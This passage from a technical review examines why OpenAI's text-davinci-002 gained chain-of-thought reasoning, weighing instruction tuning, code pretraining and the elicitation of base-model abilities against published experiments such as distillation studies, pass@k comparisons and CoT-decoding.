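Their evidence about the CoT gain is less clear, because the gain depends heavily on how direct answers are scored. Kim, Joo and colleagues also tested zero-shot prompts on BIG-Bench Hard, before and after Flan tuning. With written reasoning, T5 scored 26.7% and Flan-T5 34.1%. With direct answers, they scored 27.0% and 37.1%. Tuning helped direct answers more, so the CoT gain went from −0.3 to −3.1 points. Longpre and colleagues' figures give a gain of +7.7 points for what should be nearly the same tuned model. The two groups report similar accuracy with reasoning (34.1% and 33.9%) but very different accuracy with direct answers (37.1% and 26.2%). A likely reason is that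 Kim, Joo and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a direct answer could not be marked wrong for bad formatting.

In *OPT-IML* (2022), researchers at Meta added 14 reasoning datasets, including Flan-PaLM's nine, to the tuning data of the 30-billion-parameter OPT. The model's score on two held-out reasoning datasets rose from 12.2 to 31.6, and the best results overall came when reasoning data made up 1% of the mixture. The scores were measured with Rouge-L, which compares an output's wording with that of a reference answer. A model could improve its score a good deal by writing in the expected style, whether or not its answers were correct.

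All this suggests that what the tuning data contains matters more than whether a model is tuned. Other kinds of fine-tuning can even make reasoning worse. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, often failed to write good reasoning.

Instruction tuning could still explain text-davinci-002's chain-of-thought ability. If the human raters behind FeedME liked answers that included written reasoning, and newer source models produced more of them, text-davinci-002 would have been trained on more written reasoning than text-davinci-001. This is only a guess, because OpenAI released neither dataset.

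### Small models trained on written reasoning

If training on reasoning data can supply the ability, the effect should be easiest to see in models too small to show it on their own. The table gives accuracy in percent with written reasoning, before and after such training. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard.

| Study | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters (base) | MultiArith | 5.0 | 33.3 |
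| Fu and colleagues | T5, 3 billion (base) | GSM8K | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | Flan-T5, 3 billion (tuned) | GSM8K | 13.5 | 23.8 |
| Kim, Joo and colleagues | T5, 3 billion (base) | BBH | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| Kim, Joo and colleagues | Flan-T5, 3 billion (tuned) | BBH | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Kim, Joo and colleagues | Flan-T5, 11 billion (tuned) | BBH | 38.6 | 42.2 |

The base models started far behind Flan-T5 but nearly caught up after training on reasoning data. The 3-billion-parameter T5 ended up 3.2 points behind its instruction-tuned counterpart on GSM8K and less than half a point behind on BIG-Bench Hard. General instruction tuning made only a modest difference once a model had the reasoning data.

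Ho and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write out solutions to the training questions, kept the solutions whose final answers were right, and trained smaller GPT-3 base models on them. With up to 64 different solutions for each question, the 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 53.3% on MultiArith. The instruction-tuned text-curie-001, which is about the same size, scored 3.3% with the step-by-step cue. This comparison favors Ho and colleagues' model, which had trained on other MultiArith problems.

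As a control, they trained another copy of the model on the same questions with only the answers. It reached 15.0%, so practice with the task explains some of the improvement and the written steps explain more. But the steps helped on only seven of their twelve tests. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained on answers alone scored 76.2%, compared with 56.8% for the one trained on reasoning.

Fu and colleagues took their solutions from the base model code-davinci-002. They sampled 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K questions and kept the roughly 130,000 that ended in the right answer. Training on these also improved performance on other arithmetic problems, raising the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 24.0% to 42.3% on MultiArith. But its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning fell from 35.8% to zero, and most of that loss came within the first 10,000 examples. The model had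 learned to do arithmetic in writing but had not gained a general ability to reason.

The form of the training examples also mattered. When Fu and colleagues trained a model only on questions without solved examples in front of them, its zero-shot accuracy rose and it gradually lost its ability to use few-shot prompts. Likewise, zero-shot CoT accuracy on MultiArith rose from davinci to text-davinci-001, while few-shot CoT accuracy fell.

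The broadest training set was the CoT Collection, with 1.84 million pieces of reasoning for 1,060 tasks. OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, produced the reasoning when given the right answers. Training on this set raised T5's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 26.7% to 38.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. The set included no BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so the rise can't come from practice on the same tasks. T5's direct answers also improved, from 27.0% to 35.5%, although every training example contained reasoning. The gain with written reasoning was only about 3 points larger than the gain without it.

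Fu and colleagues think that instruction tuning brings out the ability rather than creating it. They write that it "elicits the model's full ability", which a raw pretrained model has but does not fully show. Ho and colleagues come closer to the view that tuning creates the ability, and conclude that a small model can learn to reason within a particular domain.

### Training on long reasoning traces

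Since 2025, most work of this kind has used long traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, in which the model tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. The improvements are much larger and require surprisingly little data.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same model on only 1,000 traces. It scored 50% on the same test, or 57% when they extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped.

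Both groups started from a model that already had instruction tuning. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a cleaner test, which started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Training on twenty reasoning traces from QwQ was enough to make it reason at length. Traces written by human annotators or non-reasoning models worked less well, even after careful editing.

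Researchers disagree about what such training does. Those who trained a model on twenty traces say the examples "unlock" an ability to generalize, and Li and colleagues also describe their method as eliciting long reasoning. Twenty examples seem unlikely to contain much mathematics that a 32-billion-parameter model didn't already know.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) interpret their results the opposite way in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They sampled 256 solutions per problem from base models and from versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, then grouped similar solutions. The trained models had more distinct groups of correct solutions, which they took as evidence of "new solution strategies absent in the Base model". But their similarity measure compares strings of characters, so two solutions that use the same idea with very different wording could land in separate groups,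 especially when the traces are long.

The size of the student model also matters. *BREAD* (2025) found that training models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces that had helped models with 14 and 32 billion can make the smaller models worse. So whether the data can supply the ability depends on the base model.

### A new format or a new ability

The main objection to this line of evidence is that a gain after brief training may reflect only a change in output format. The model may already have been able to solve the problems and learned only to write out its steps, or to put its answer where the marking program looks for it.

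Format can have large effects. In one experiment in *OPT-IML*, adding solved examples to the tuning prompts lowered the five-shot score on reasoning tasks from 18.3 to 3.3. The models had begun to give short answers even when the examples in the prompt showed reasoning. Changing the separators between the examples at test time recovered much of the lost score, which would be impossible if the models had forgotten how to reason. Yu and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

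Li and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of the same 4,618 traces and averaging its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers (a separate set of similar size) | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
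| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |

Wrong answers and false arithmetic in the traces did little harm, so the model was not learning mathematical facts from them. But shuffling the steps, which leaves their wording intact, erased the improvement. A model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps missing wrote about nine times as much as before and used phrases like "wait" 45 times as often, but its accuracy fell. These results rule out the crudest version of the objection, that a model only has to sound as if it is reasoning. They fit equally well with a model that learns to check and revise its work and with one that learns to use checking skills it already had.

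Another control is to withhold the format at test time. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) trained two models that process images and text on reasoning in three fixed stages, then tested them with ordinary prompts that didn't mention the stages. Accuracy was still 2.3 to 7.6 points higher than before training. Because the reasoning traces used for training came from the same benchmarks as the tests, practice on those benchmarks could also explain the gain. Comparing the results with answer-only training, as Ho and colleagues did, would help rule out that explanation.

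A better way to separate the two explanations is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and its tuned version solves it in 60%. The gap is large on a single attempt but nearly closes with 64, because the base model then has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. In this case, tuning mostly made a rare success common. If the base model's chance of success on each attempt is instead practically zero, the gap remains however many attempts it gets.

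A tuned model would therefore show evidence of a new ability if it stayed ahead at large k on kinds of problems that were not in its training data, even when the base model was given worked examples that show the format. If the base model catches up, tuning changed how often or in what form the model used an ability it already had. This test has limits, since a model can guess some answers correctly given many attempts, and no finite number of failures proves that p is zero. After 256 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that p is below about 1.2%.

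Studies that use pass@k have found both patterns. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The trained version scored clearly higher at every k, and the paper concludes that it had learned new reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, agree about the result but dispute the explanation. They trained their own model on a teacher's solutions, only to questions that the base model could already sometimes answer. Its accuracy on single attempts improved significantly, but its pass@k at large k did not, whereas DeepSeek's model improved on both. They infer that the teacher's reasoning style makes a model more reliable, but that only new knowledge lets it solve new problems. DeepSeek reportedly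 used 800,000 responses, so the two training sets probably differed in size as well as content, and size might explain some of the difference in results.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain as a change of format. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct solutions from a copy of the model that had been through reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 74.2%. Those solutions were not noticeably longer and had no more phrases like "wait", so the difference was in something less visible than format.

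Yu and colleagues also cite some evidence of transfer from Yao and others (2026), who found that models trained on written reasoning can combine simple skills to solve more complex problems they had not seen. This is closer to a new ability than anything in the 2022 comparison. The corresponding test for text-davinci-002 would give its base model, code-davinci-002, the same worked examples and measure how much of the gap remains.

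## The view that a new base model, trained on code, made the difference

The other prominent explanation is that text-davinci-002 had a better base model, code-davinci-002, which was trained on code as well as ordinary text. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) gave the best-known version in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a blog post published in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They tried to trace each ability of OpenAI's models to a stage of training, and thought chain-of-thought reasoning was likely "a magical side product of training on code".

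### An argument by elimination

Their argument has four premises:

1. Text-davinci-002 descends from code-davinci-002, and both models reason well with a chain of thought.
2. The original GPT-3 had no training on code, and it cannot reason this way.
3. Text-davinci-001 had instruction tuning but still reasons poorly, so tuning may not be the cause.
4. Google's PaLM can reason with a chain of thought, and its training data include code.

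Fu, Peng and Khot saw instruction tuning and training on code as the two major differences between the 002 models and earlier ones. Since tuning seemed to be ruled out, they called code "the number one suspect".

OpenAI's model index confirms the lineage in the first premise. The second premise is too strong, because davinci gained a lot on MultiArith from worked examples. GPT-3's training data may also have included some code. The post first described the 001 models as meant only for text or only for code, but "only" was later changed to "mainly", with a note that the training data were still a mixture.

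The third premise was originally that text-davinci-001 "cannot do CoT". After a correction by Denny Zhou, a co-author of the chain-of-thought paper, it became that the model can do CoT but "the performance is significantly worse". Even this weaker claim has little support. Fu, Peng and Khot cite the first version of the chain-of-thought paper, in which the tuned model did worse than LaMDA on the last-letters task but much better than davinci.

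Zhou's correction bears on whether code made the difference. If the older models could not reason in writing at all, something new in code-davinci-002 must have supplied the ability, and code would be a natural candidate. But any general improvement to the base model could have strengthened the ability if the older models already had a weak form of it.

PaLM is weak evidence because it differs from GPT-3 in many other ways, including having up to three times as many parameters. Code was also a small part of its training data (the post gives 5% in one place and 8% in another). A model that reasoned well without any code in its training data would count against the argument. LaMDA, which Google built for dialogue, benefits from few-shot CoT, but *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the models trained on code.

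Training on code is not enough by itself, though it might still be necessary. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *To Code, or Not to Code?* that the training data of BLOOM, a large open model, included code. Yet Fu, Peng and Khot count BLOOM among the models that are "not so strong" and say they do not know why.

The most interesting evidence from Fu, Peng and Khot involves a smaller model, code-cushman-001. They believe it developed from the original Codex, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning a GPT-3 variant with 12 billion parameters. They report that text-davinci-001 sometimes reasons worse than this much smaller model. They also cite HELM, a large evaluation of language models by Liang and others, which found strong reasoning in models trained on code, including code-cushman-001. A newer and larger base model is less likely to explain these results, so they support the code explanation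 more directly than any comparison involving code-davinci-002. The comparison with text-davinci-001 still doesn't isolate the effect of code, because OpenAI had tuned that model on instructions, and instruction tuning can lower scores on some tests.

Fu, Peng and Khot described all of this evidence as correlational and wrote that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause. At the end of their post, they classed the claim about code as a hypothesis they tended to believe, meaning that the evidence for it was positive but not strong enough.

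They also suggested why code might help. A procedural program solves a task one step at a time, and an object-oriented program breaks a complex task into simpler ones. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about short functions in their training data, where each line depends on values computed in earlier lines. This makes the hypothesis plausible, but textbooks and worked solutions in ordinary text have the same structure.

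### Whether the base model or its code explains the gap

An argument by elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. Fu, Peng and Khot started with two, but later in the same post they argued that OpenAI had probably not built code-davinci-002 on the original davinci. If they are right, there are more than two explanations to consider.

Proponents of this view had two main reasons for thinking code-davinci-002 was a new base model. Its training data run into 2021, while GPT-3's end in 2019. It can also take in 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,048 for davinci. GPT models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in a text, so a model trained on 2,048 positions has no learned numbers for later ones. Extending such a model without further training is difficult and can badly damage its performance.

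These facts show that OpenAI did a good deal of new training, but not that it started from scratch. It could have added positions to davinci and continued training on newer text and code, much as it had made the first Codex from a GPT-3 variant. Fu, Peng and Khot also suggested that the GPT-3.5 models might use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. This would let a model be much larger than GPT-3 without needing more computation to run. They called the idea of a larger base model an "educated guess".

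The known differences between the two models are as follows.

| | davinci | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest training data | October 2019 | June 2021 |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Code in the training data | Probably little | Yes, amount undisclosed |
| Amount of training data | About 300 billion tokens | Undisclosed |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Undisclosed |

The post bases its estimate of the amount of code on the paper about the original Codex. OpenAI trained that model on 159 gigabytes of code, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text. It may have used a very different amount for code-davinci-002.

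Any of these differences could have improved reasoning. More training or more parameters would probably have helped on most tasks, and newer web text may contain more worked solutions. The longer input window is less likely to explain better results on MultiArith, because the eight worked examples also fit into davinci's window. But training on longer passages might teach a model to use information from far back in a text. Peter Liu, a researcher at Google Brain, suggested that code has the same benefit, since a program may have to close a bracket that was opened much earlier or call a function that was defined much earlier. Even if code-davinci-002 were better at using distant information, it would be hard to tell whether it had learned this from code or from longer passages.

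The claim that the base model explains the gap between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 has much more support than the claim that code explains why the base model was better. OpenAI used the same tuning method for both models, and Fu, Peng and Khot report that code-davinci-002, given complex chains of thought as examples, had the best results to date on GSM8K and other mathematics tests. The base model therefore had the ability before OpenAI tuned it to make text-davinci-002.

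But they also thought OpenAI had very likely tuned code-davinci-002 on instructions, even though OpenAI calls it a base model. If so, its strength would not show what pretraining had done by itself.

To separate the effects of code and tuning, they proposed comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 and Flan-T5. All three have 11 to 12 billion parameters and, they thought, similar training text. Comparing T5 with Flan-T5 would be a good way to measure the effect of instruction tuning. But code-cushman-001 comes from a different company and has a different architecture, so comparing it with T5 would again mix the effect of code with the effects of other differences.

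### Experiments that vary the amount of code

A better test is to pretrain models with different amounts of code and keep everything else the same. Ma and colleagues and Aryabumi and colleagues both tried this, as did Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*

| Study | Parameters | Share of code | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
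| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | None or about a third | More for the model with code |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 0% to 100% | Equal in the main comparisons |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 0% to 90% | Equal in total, or equal in ordinary text |

Ma and colleagues compared PanGu, an existing Chinese model trained on 100 gigabytes of text, with a model of the same size that they trained on a similar 100 gigabytes plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained with code scored higher on all four of their general reasoning tests, by 0.1 to 4.5 points. The largest gain, on a logic test, may be due to chance. The reported scores for that test are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that it had only 22 questions and that the models differed on just one.

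Petty and colleagues point out that the comparison is also uneven. They count about 42 billion training tokens for the model with code and about 26.5 billion for the one without. The two models also differed in the number of attention heads and in some training settings. Some of the small improvement could come from these differences.

Of the three groups, only Ma and colleagues report anything like a CoT gain. The table shows percent accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and E-KAR, a set of analogy problems from China's civil service exam.

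| Test | Training data | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Text only | 45.93 | 68.76 | 22.8 |
| ScienceQA | Text and code | 46.06 | 70.30 | 24.2 |
| E-KAR | Text only | 32.24 | 69.55 | 37.3 |
| E-KAR | Text and code | 36.12 | 72.84 | 36.7 |

They concluded that the model with code "can better use CoT information for reasoning". It reached the highest scores, but its gain from CoT was only 1.4 points larger than that of the model without code on ScienceQA, and 0.6 points smaller on E-KAR. On these numbers, code made almost no difference to how much the model benefited from reasoning.

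The researchers also supplied this reasoning in the input along with the question, rather than having the models write it. They then picked the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. This tests whether a model can use an explanation that someone else has written. Text-davinci-002's chain-of-thought ability also includes writing the explanation, which is probably harder.

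Ma and colleagues also tried adding code at the instruction-tuning stage. Compared with tuning on text instructions alone, this raised the 2.6-billion-parameter text model's scores on two of the four general reasoning tests and lowered them on the other two. If code was responsible for text-davinci-002's reasoning, it more likely had that effect during pretraining than during instruction tuning.

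Aryabumi and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled set of experiments, pretraining 64 models. In one experiment, they trained 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the share of code. Average performance on natural-language reasoning tests was highest with 25% code, but only 3.4% higher than with no code. It held up until code reached 75% of the data and then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained without code. The models' knowledge of the world declined steadily as code replaced text.

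The order of training mattered more. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text did 8.8% better at reasoning than one trained only on text for the same number of tokens. These percentages are relative, so if the text-only model scored 50%, the other would score 54.4%. OpenAI trained the first Codex on text first and then code, so even this modest gain may not apply to code-davinci-002.

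The quality of the code also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the code in a code-only model's training data with synthetic Python problems that had formally verified solutions, the model's reasoning scores rose by 9%. Two base models trained on the same share of code could therefore differ noticeably in reasoning.

However, none of this measures chain-of-thought reasoning. The eleven reasoning tests include completing a sentence, deciding whether one statement follows from another and working out what a pronoun refers to. A model can do most of these in one step, and Aryabumi and colleagues report no chain-of-thought gains.

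Petty and colleagues dealt most carefully with the fact that adding code to a fixed amount of training means removing text. In one series of models they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced text with code. In another they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added code on top. For a share of code m, the total in the second series is

N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

so a model with 50% code trains on 264 billion tokens. They also trained text-only models on the same totals, so that extra training could not pass for a benefit of code, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

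Training on code improved accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic with large numbers, and the improvement grew with the number of digits. When the total amount of training data was fixed, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code. Code also helped models translate sentences into logical notation, but it lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, word structure, implied meaning and reasoning about fantasy scenarios. In the comparison the study describes most fully, code significantly increased the differences between tasks and raised the upper end of the range, but the average change was not significant. The study's conclusion that code helps in aggregate is therefore stronger than this result supports.

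The arithmetic result fits the 2022 measurements best, since text-davinci-002 had a large advantage on MultiArith. But Petty and colleagues asked for answers directly, so if code has the same effect in larger models, it would raise scores both with and without reasoning, and could leave the gain from chain-of-thought unchanged.

All these models are also too small to settle the question. The largest has 2.8 billion parameters, and even text-curie-001, with about 6.7 billion, gained nothing from a chain of thought on MultiArith. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot show how code affects abilities that appear only in models with billions of parameters. A direct test would compare the accuracy, with and without written reasoning, of two much larger models that differ only in whether their training data included code. Few developers now have a reason to train a large model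 without code. Aryabumi and colleagues note that code makes up 17% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3, about four times the share for Llama 2.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

The base model could also have improved without any single ingredient being responsible. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead defines emergence in terms of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text.

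The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about one in nine. More parameters, more data and more computing power can all lower the loss, so the loss combines several of the differences between davinci and code-davinci-002 into one number.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including GSM8K with few-shot CoT, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained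 on no more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on these four tests.

They describe such an ability with a threshold η. Performance above chance is zero while the loss L is at or above η, and a function f(L) that rises as the loss falls once L is below it. With the amount of data fixed, they use a known relation between loss and the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability should appear:

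N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This explains why an ability can seem to depend on size when researchers compare models trained on the same amount of data. A smaller model can also reach the threshold if it trains for longer.

Applied to OpenAI's models, the idea is that code-davinci-002 may have reasoned better than davinci simply because it predicted text better. Training on code would then be one of several possible contributors. This fits the corrected version of the third premise well, because a weak ability in the older models could have become a strong one as the loss fell further.

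However, the threshold may be less sharp than it looks. A GSM8K answer gets full credit or none, and a model usually has to get several steps right to earn it. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves about 3% of such problems. At 90% per step, it solves 59%. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Du and colleagues checked for this kind of effect using scores that give partial credit and still found a threshold, but they tested only two multiple-choice exams this way, not GSM8K. They also did not compare GSM8K results with and without a chain of thought, so they did not measure the CoT gain.

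A larger problem is that losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data. Ma and colleagues' model trained with code finished at a loss of about 2.25, which seems very close to the threshold. But that number depends on the model's vocabulary and on how predictable its mixture of Chinese text and Python is, so it is weak evidence of whether the model was about to start solving GSM8K problems. Du and colleagues also cite Shin and others, who found that models that predict text better do not always use examples in a prompt better when the training data change, as they did between davinci and code-davinci-002.

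Du and colleagues suggest measuring how well different models predict the same public text, adjusting for their vocabularies. Comparing davinci and code-davinci-002 this way would show whether the newer model was better at predicting ordinary text or mainly at predicting code. OpenAI published no such comparison, and outsiders could no longer make one after it withdrew the models.

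## The view that tuning brings out what pretraining already supplied

If code-davinci-002 could already reason in writing, OpenAI's tuning may only have made that ability easier to reach. On this view, tuning is a form of elicitation, meaning that it gets a model to show an ability its weights already support. The main evidence is that several base models reason much better, without further training, when researchers change the prompt or how they draw answers from the model.

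### Base models that reason when prompted

davinci was not the only untuned model to gain from a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues used a version of LaMDA that Google had only pretrained, on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Eight worked examples raised its accuracy from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith and from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K.

The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM became more accurate even without examples, when Kojima and colleagues gave it only the step-by-step cue. The table compares its accuracy with that of text-davinci-002, first without the cue and then with it.

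| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (base) | 12.5 → 43.0 (+30.5) | 25.5 → 66.1 (+40.6) |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 10.4 → 40.7 (+30.3) | 17.7 → 78.7 (+61.0) |

On GSM8K, the cue helped the untuned PaLM model as much as the tuned model. A model can therefore respond to the cue with useful reasoning without instruction tuning. But PaLM has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so a smaller model might still need the tuning.

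The worked examples are unlikely to have taught LaMDA how to solve the problems, because much smaller versions of LaMDA received the same examples and did worse than with direct prompting, writing fluent but illogical steps. The larger model must have already had some ability that the smaller ones lacked. It also needed the content of the steps, not just more room to compute. LaMDA scored 7.7% on MultiArith when the examples contained rows of dots in place of reasoning, and 5.7% when they contained only an equation.

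### The small amount of tuning data

Another argument for elicitation is that tuning uses very little data. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 human demonstrations would total 13 million tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining text. The dataset that got Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length was even smaller, at twenty traces. Datasets this small can hardly contain all the language, arithmetic and general knowledge that reasoning requires, so most of that must come from pretraining.

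A small tuning dataset makes elicitation more plausible but doesn't prove it. A short text can teach something new, and a page is enough to explain long division. A model might know arithmetic facts from pretraining but lack a reliable procedure for combining them, which a small dataset could supply. The number of human-written examples also understates the amount of training, because developers can train on the same examples several times, and in reinforcement learning the model learns from many of its own answers.

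If tuning adds little, tuned models should succeed and fail on the same tasks as their base models. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Each base model got a few solved examples, and each tuned model got only the instruction. The base and tuned models' scores were significantly correlated across tasks, and on the tasks least like the tuning data, no tuned model beat chance unless its base model did too.

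Their work extends a 2024 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, in which Lu and others proposed that some of the abilities Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent come from a model's capacity to learn from its prompt.

However, a correlation is weak evidence for a strict limit. Some tasks are harder than others for any model, so the scores would be correlated even if tuning had added some ability on every task. The tuned models also did better on tasks that resembled their tuning data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared overall task scores, so their results provide little evidence about the CoT gain.

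### Reasoning in a base model's less likely answers

Prompts always bring in some human guidance. To avoid this, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models only a question and the "A:" that opens an answer. Models usually write by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. For a plain question this tends to produce a direct answer with no reasoning. Wang and Zhou looked for reasoning among the alternatives, using a method called CoT-decoding:

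1. Find the k most likely first tokens of the answer. They used k = 10.
2. Start a separate answer with each of these tokens and continue it greedily.
3. Locate the final answer in each text and measure how confident the model was when writing it.
4. Choose the final answer with the highest confidence, or add up the confidence of all the texts that agree and choose the highest total.

For a final answer of n tokens, the confidence is

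Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position. Suppose the answer is "64". If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up 0.02, then gives "4" 0.90 and the runner-up 0.06, the confidence is (0.93 + 0.84)/2 = 0.885.

One of their test questions asks for the price of 16 glasses, when a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60% of that. The right answer is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64 dollars. Google's base model PaLM-2 Large produced these answers, among others:

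| Rank of the first token | What the model wrote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | One sentence giving $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | One sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | A step-by-step calculation ending in $64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote among these five would choose 60. But the four wrong answers have a total confidence of only 0.177, so CoT-decoding chooses 64 under either rule.

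Much of the improvement comes from choosing texts by confidence. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when choosing the text with the highest overall probability, and 72% when choosing by confidence. Of the texts chosen by confidence, 88% contained a chain of thought.

The next table shows the percent accuracy of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, with greedy decoding and with CoT-decoding. The year parity questions ask whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

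| Test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 → 25.1 | 31.2 → 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 → 45.7 | 37.8 → 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 → 66.0 | 62.2 → 73.5 |

On two of the three tests, the base model with CoT-decoding beat the tuned model with greedy decoding. On GSM8K, CoT-decoding raised the base PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the tuned version's 67.8%.

But CoT-decoding also improved the tuned Mistral model. When both versions use it, the tuned one leads by 13.1 points on GSM8K, down from 21.3 with greedy decoding, and by 20.8 on MultiArith, down from 23.5. So CoT-decoding recovers part of the gain from tuning this model, but only a small part on MultiArith.

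CoT-decoding also works best on easy problems. In one task, the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after a series of possible flips. CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce correct reasoning when a solution took one or two steps and began to struggle at three. For the harder artificial tasks, they thought worked examples played more of a "teaching" role. This gives the opposing view some support, since tuning data with worked solutions could teach in the same way.

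### Sampling the answers a base model considers likely

Later work compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. Some researchers suspect that this training only sharpens the base model, making its most likely answers even more likely. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) reasoned that, if so, the base model could be sharpened directly, without the training.

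If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes the text x, they sample from a "power distribution" in which the probability of x is proportional to

p(x)^α, with α > 1

In the experiments, α = 4 worked best. If one text is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a model can start with A, which leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the two methods weigh the first token like this:

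- Low temperature: 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the model starts with A 31% of the time.
- Power distribution: 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it starts with A 57% of the time.

The power distribution favors A because A leads to the most likely complete answer. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where a first step can seem plausible but lead only to poor continuations.

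Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require adding up every possible text. They approximate it with a standard statistical method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

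min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

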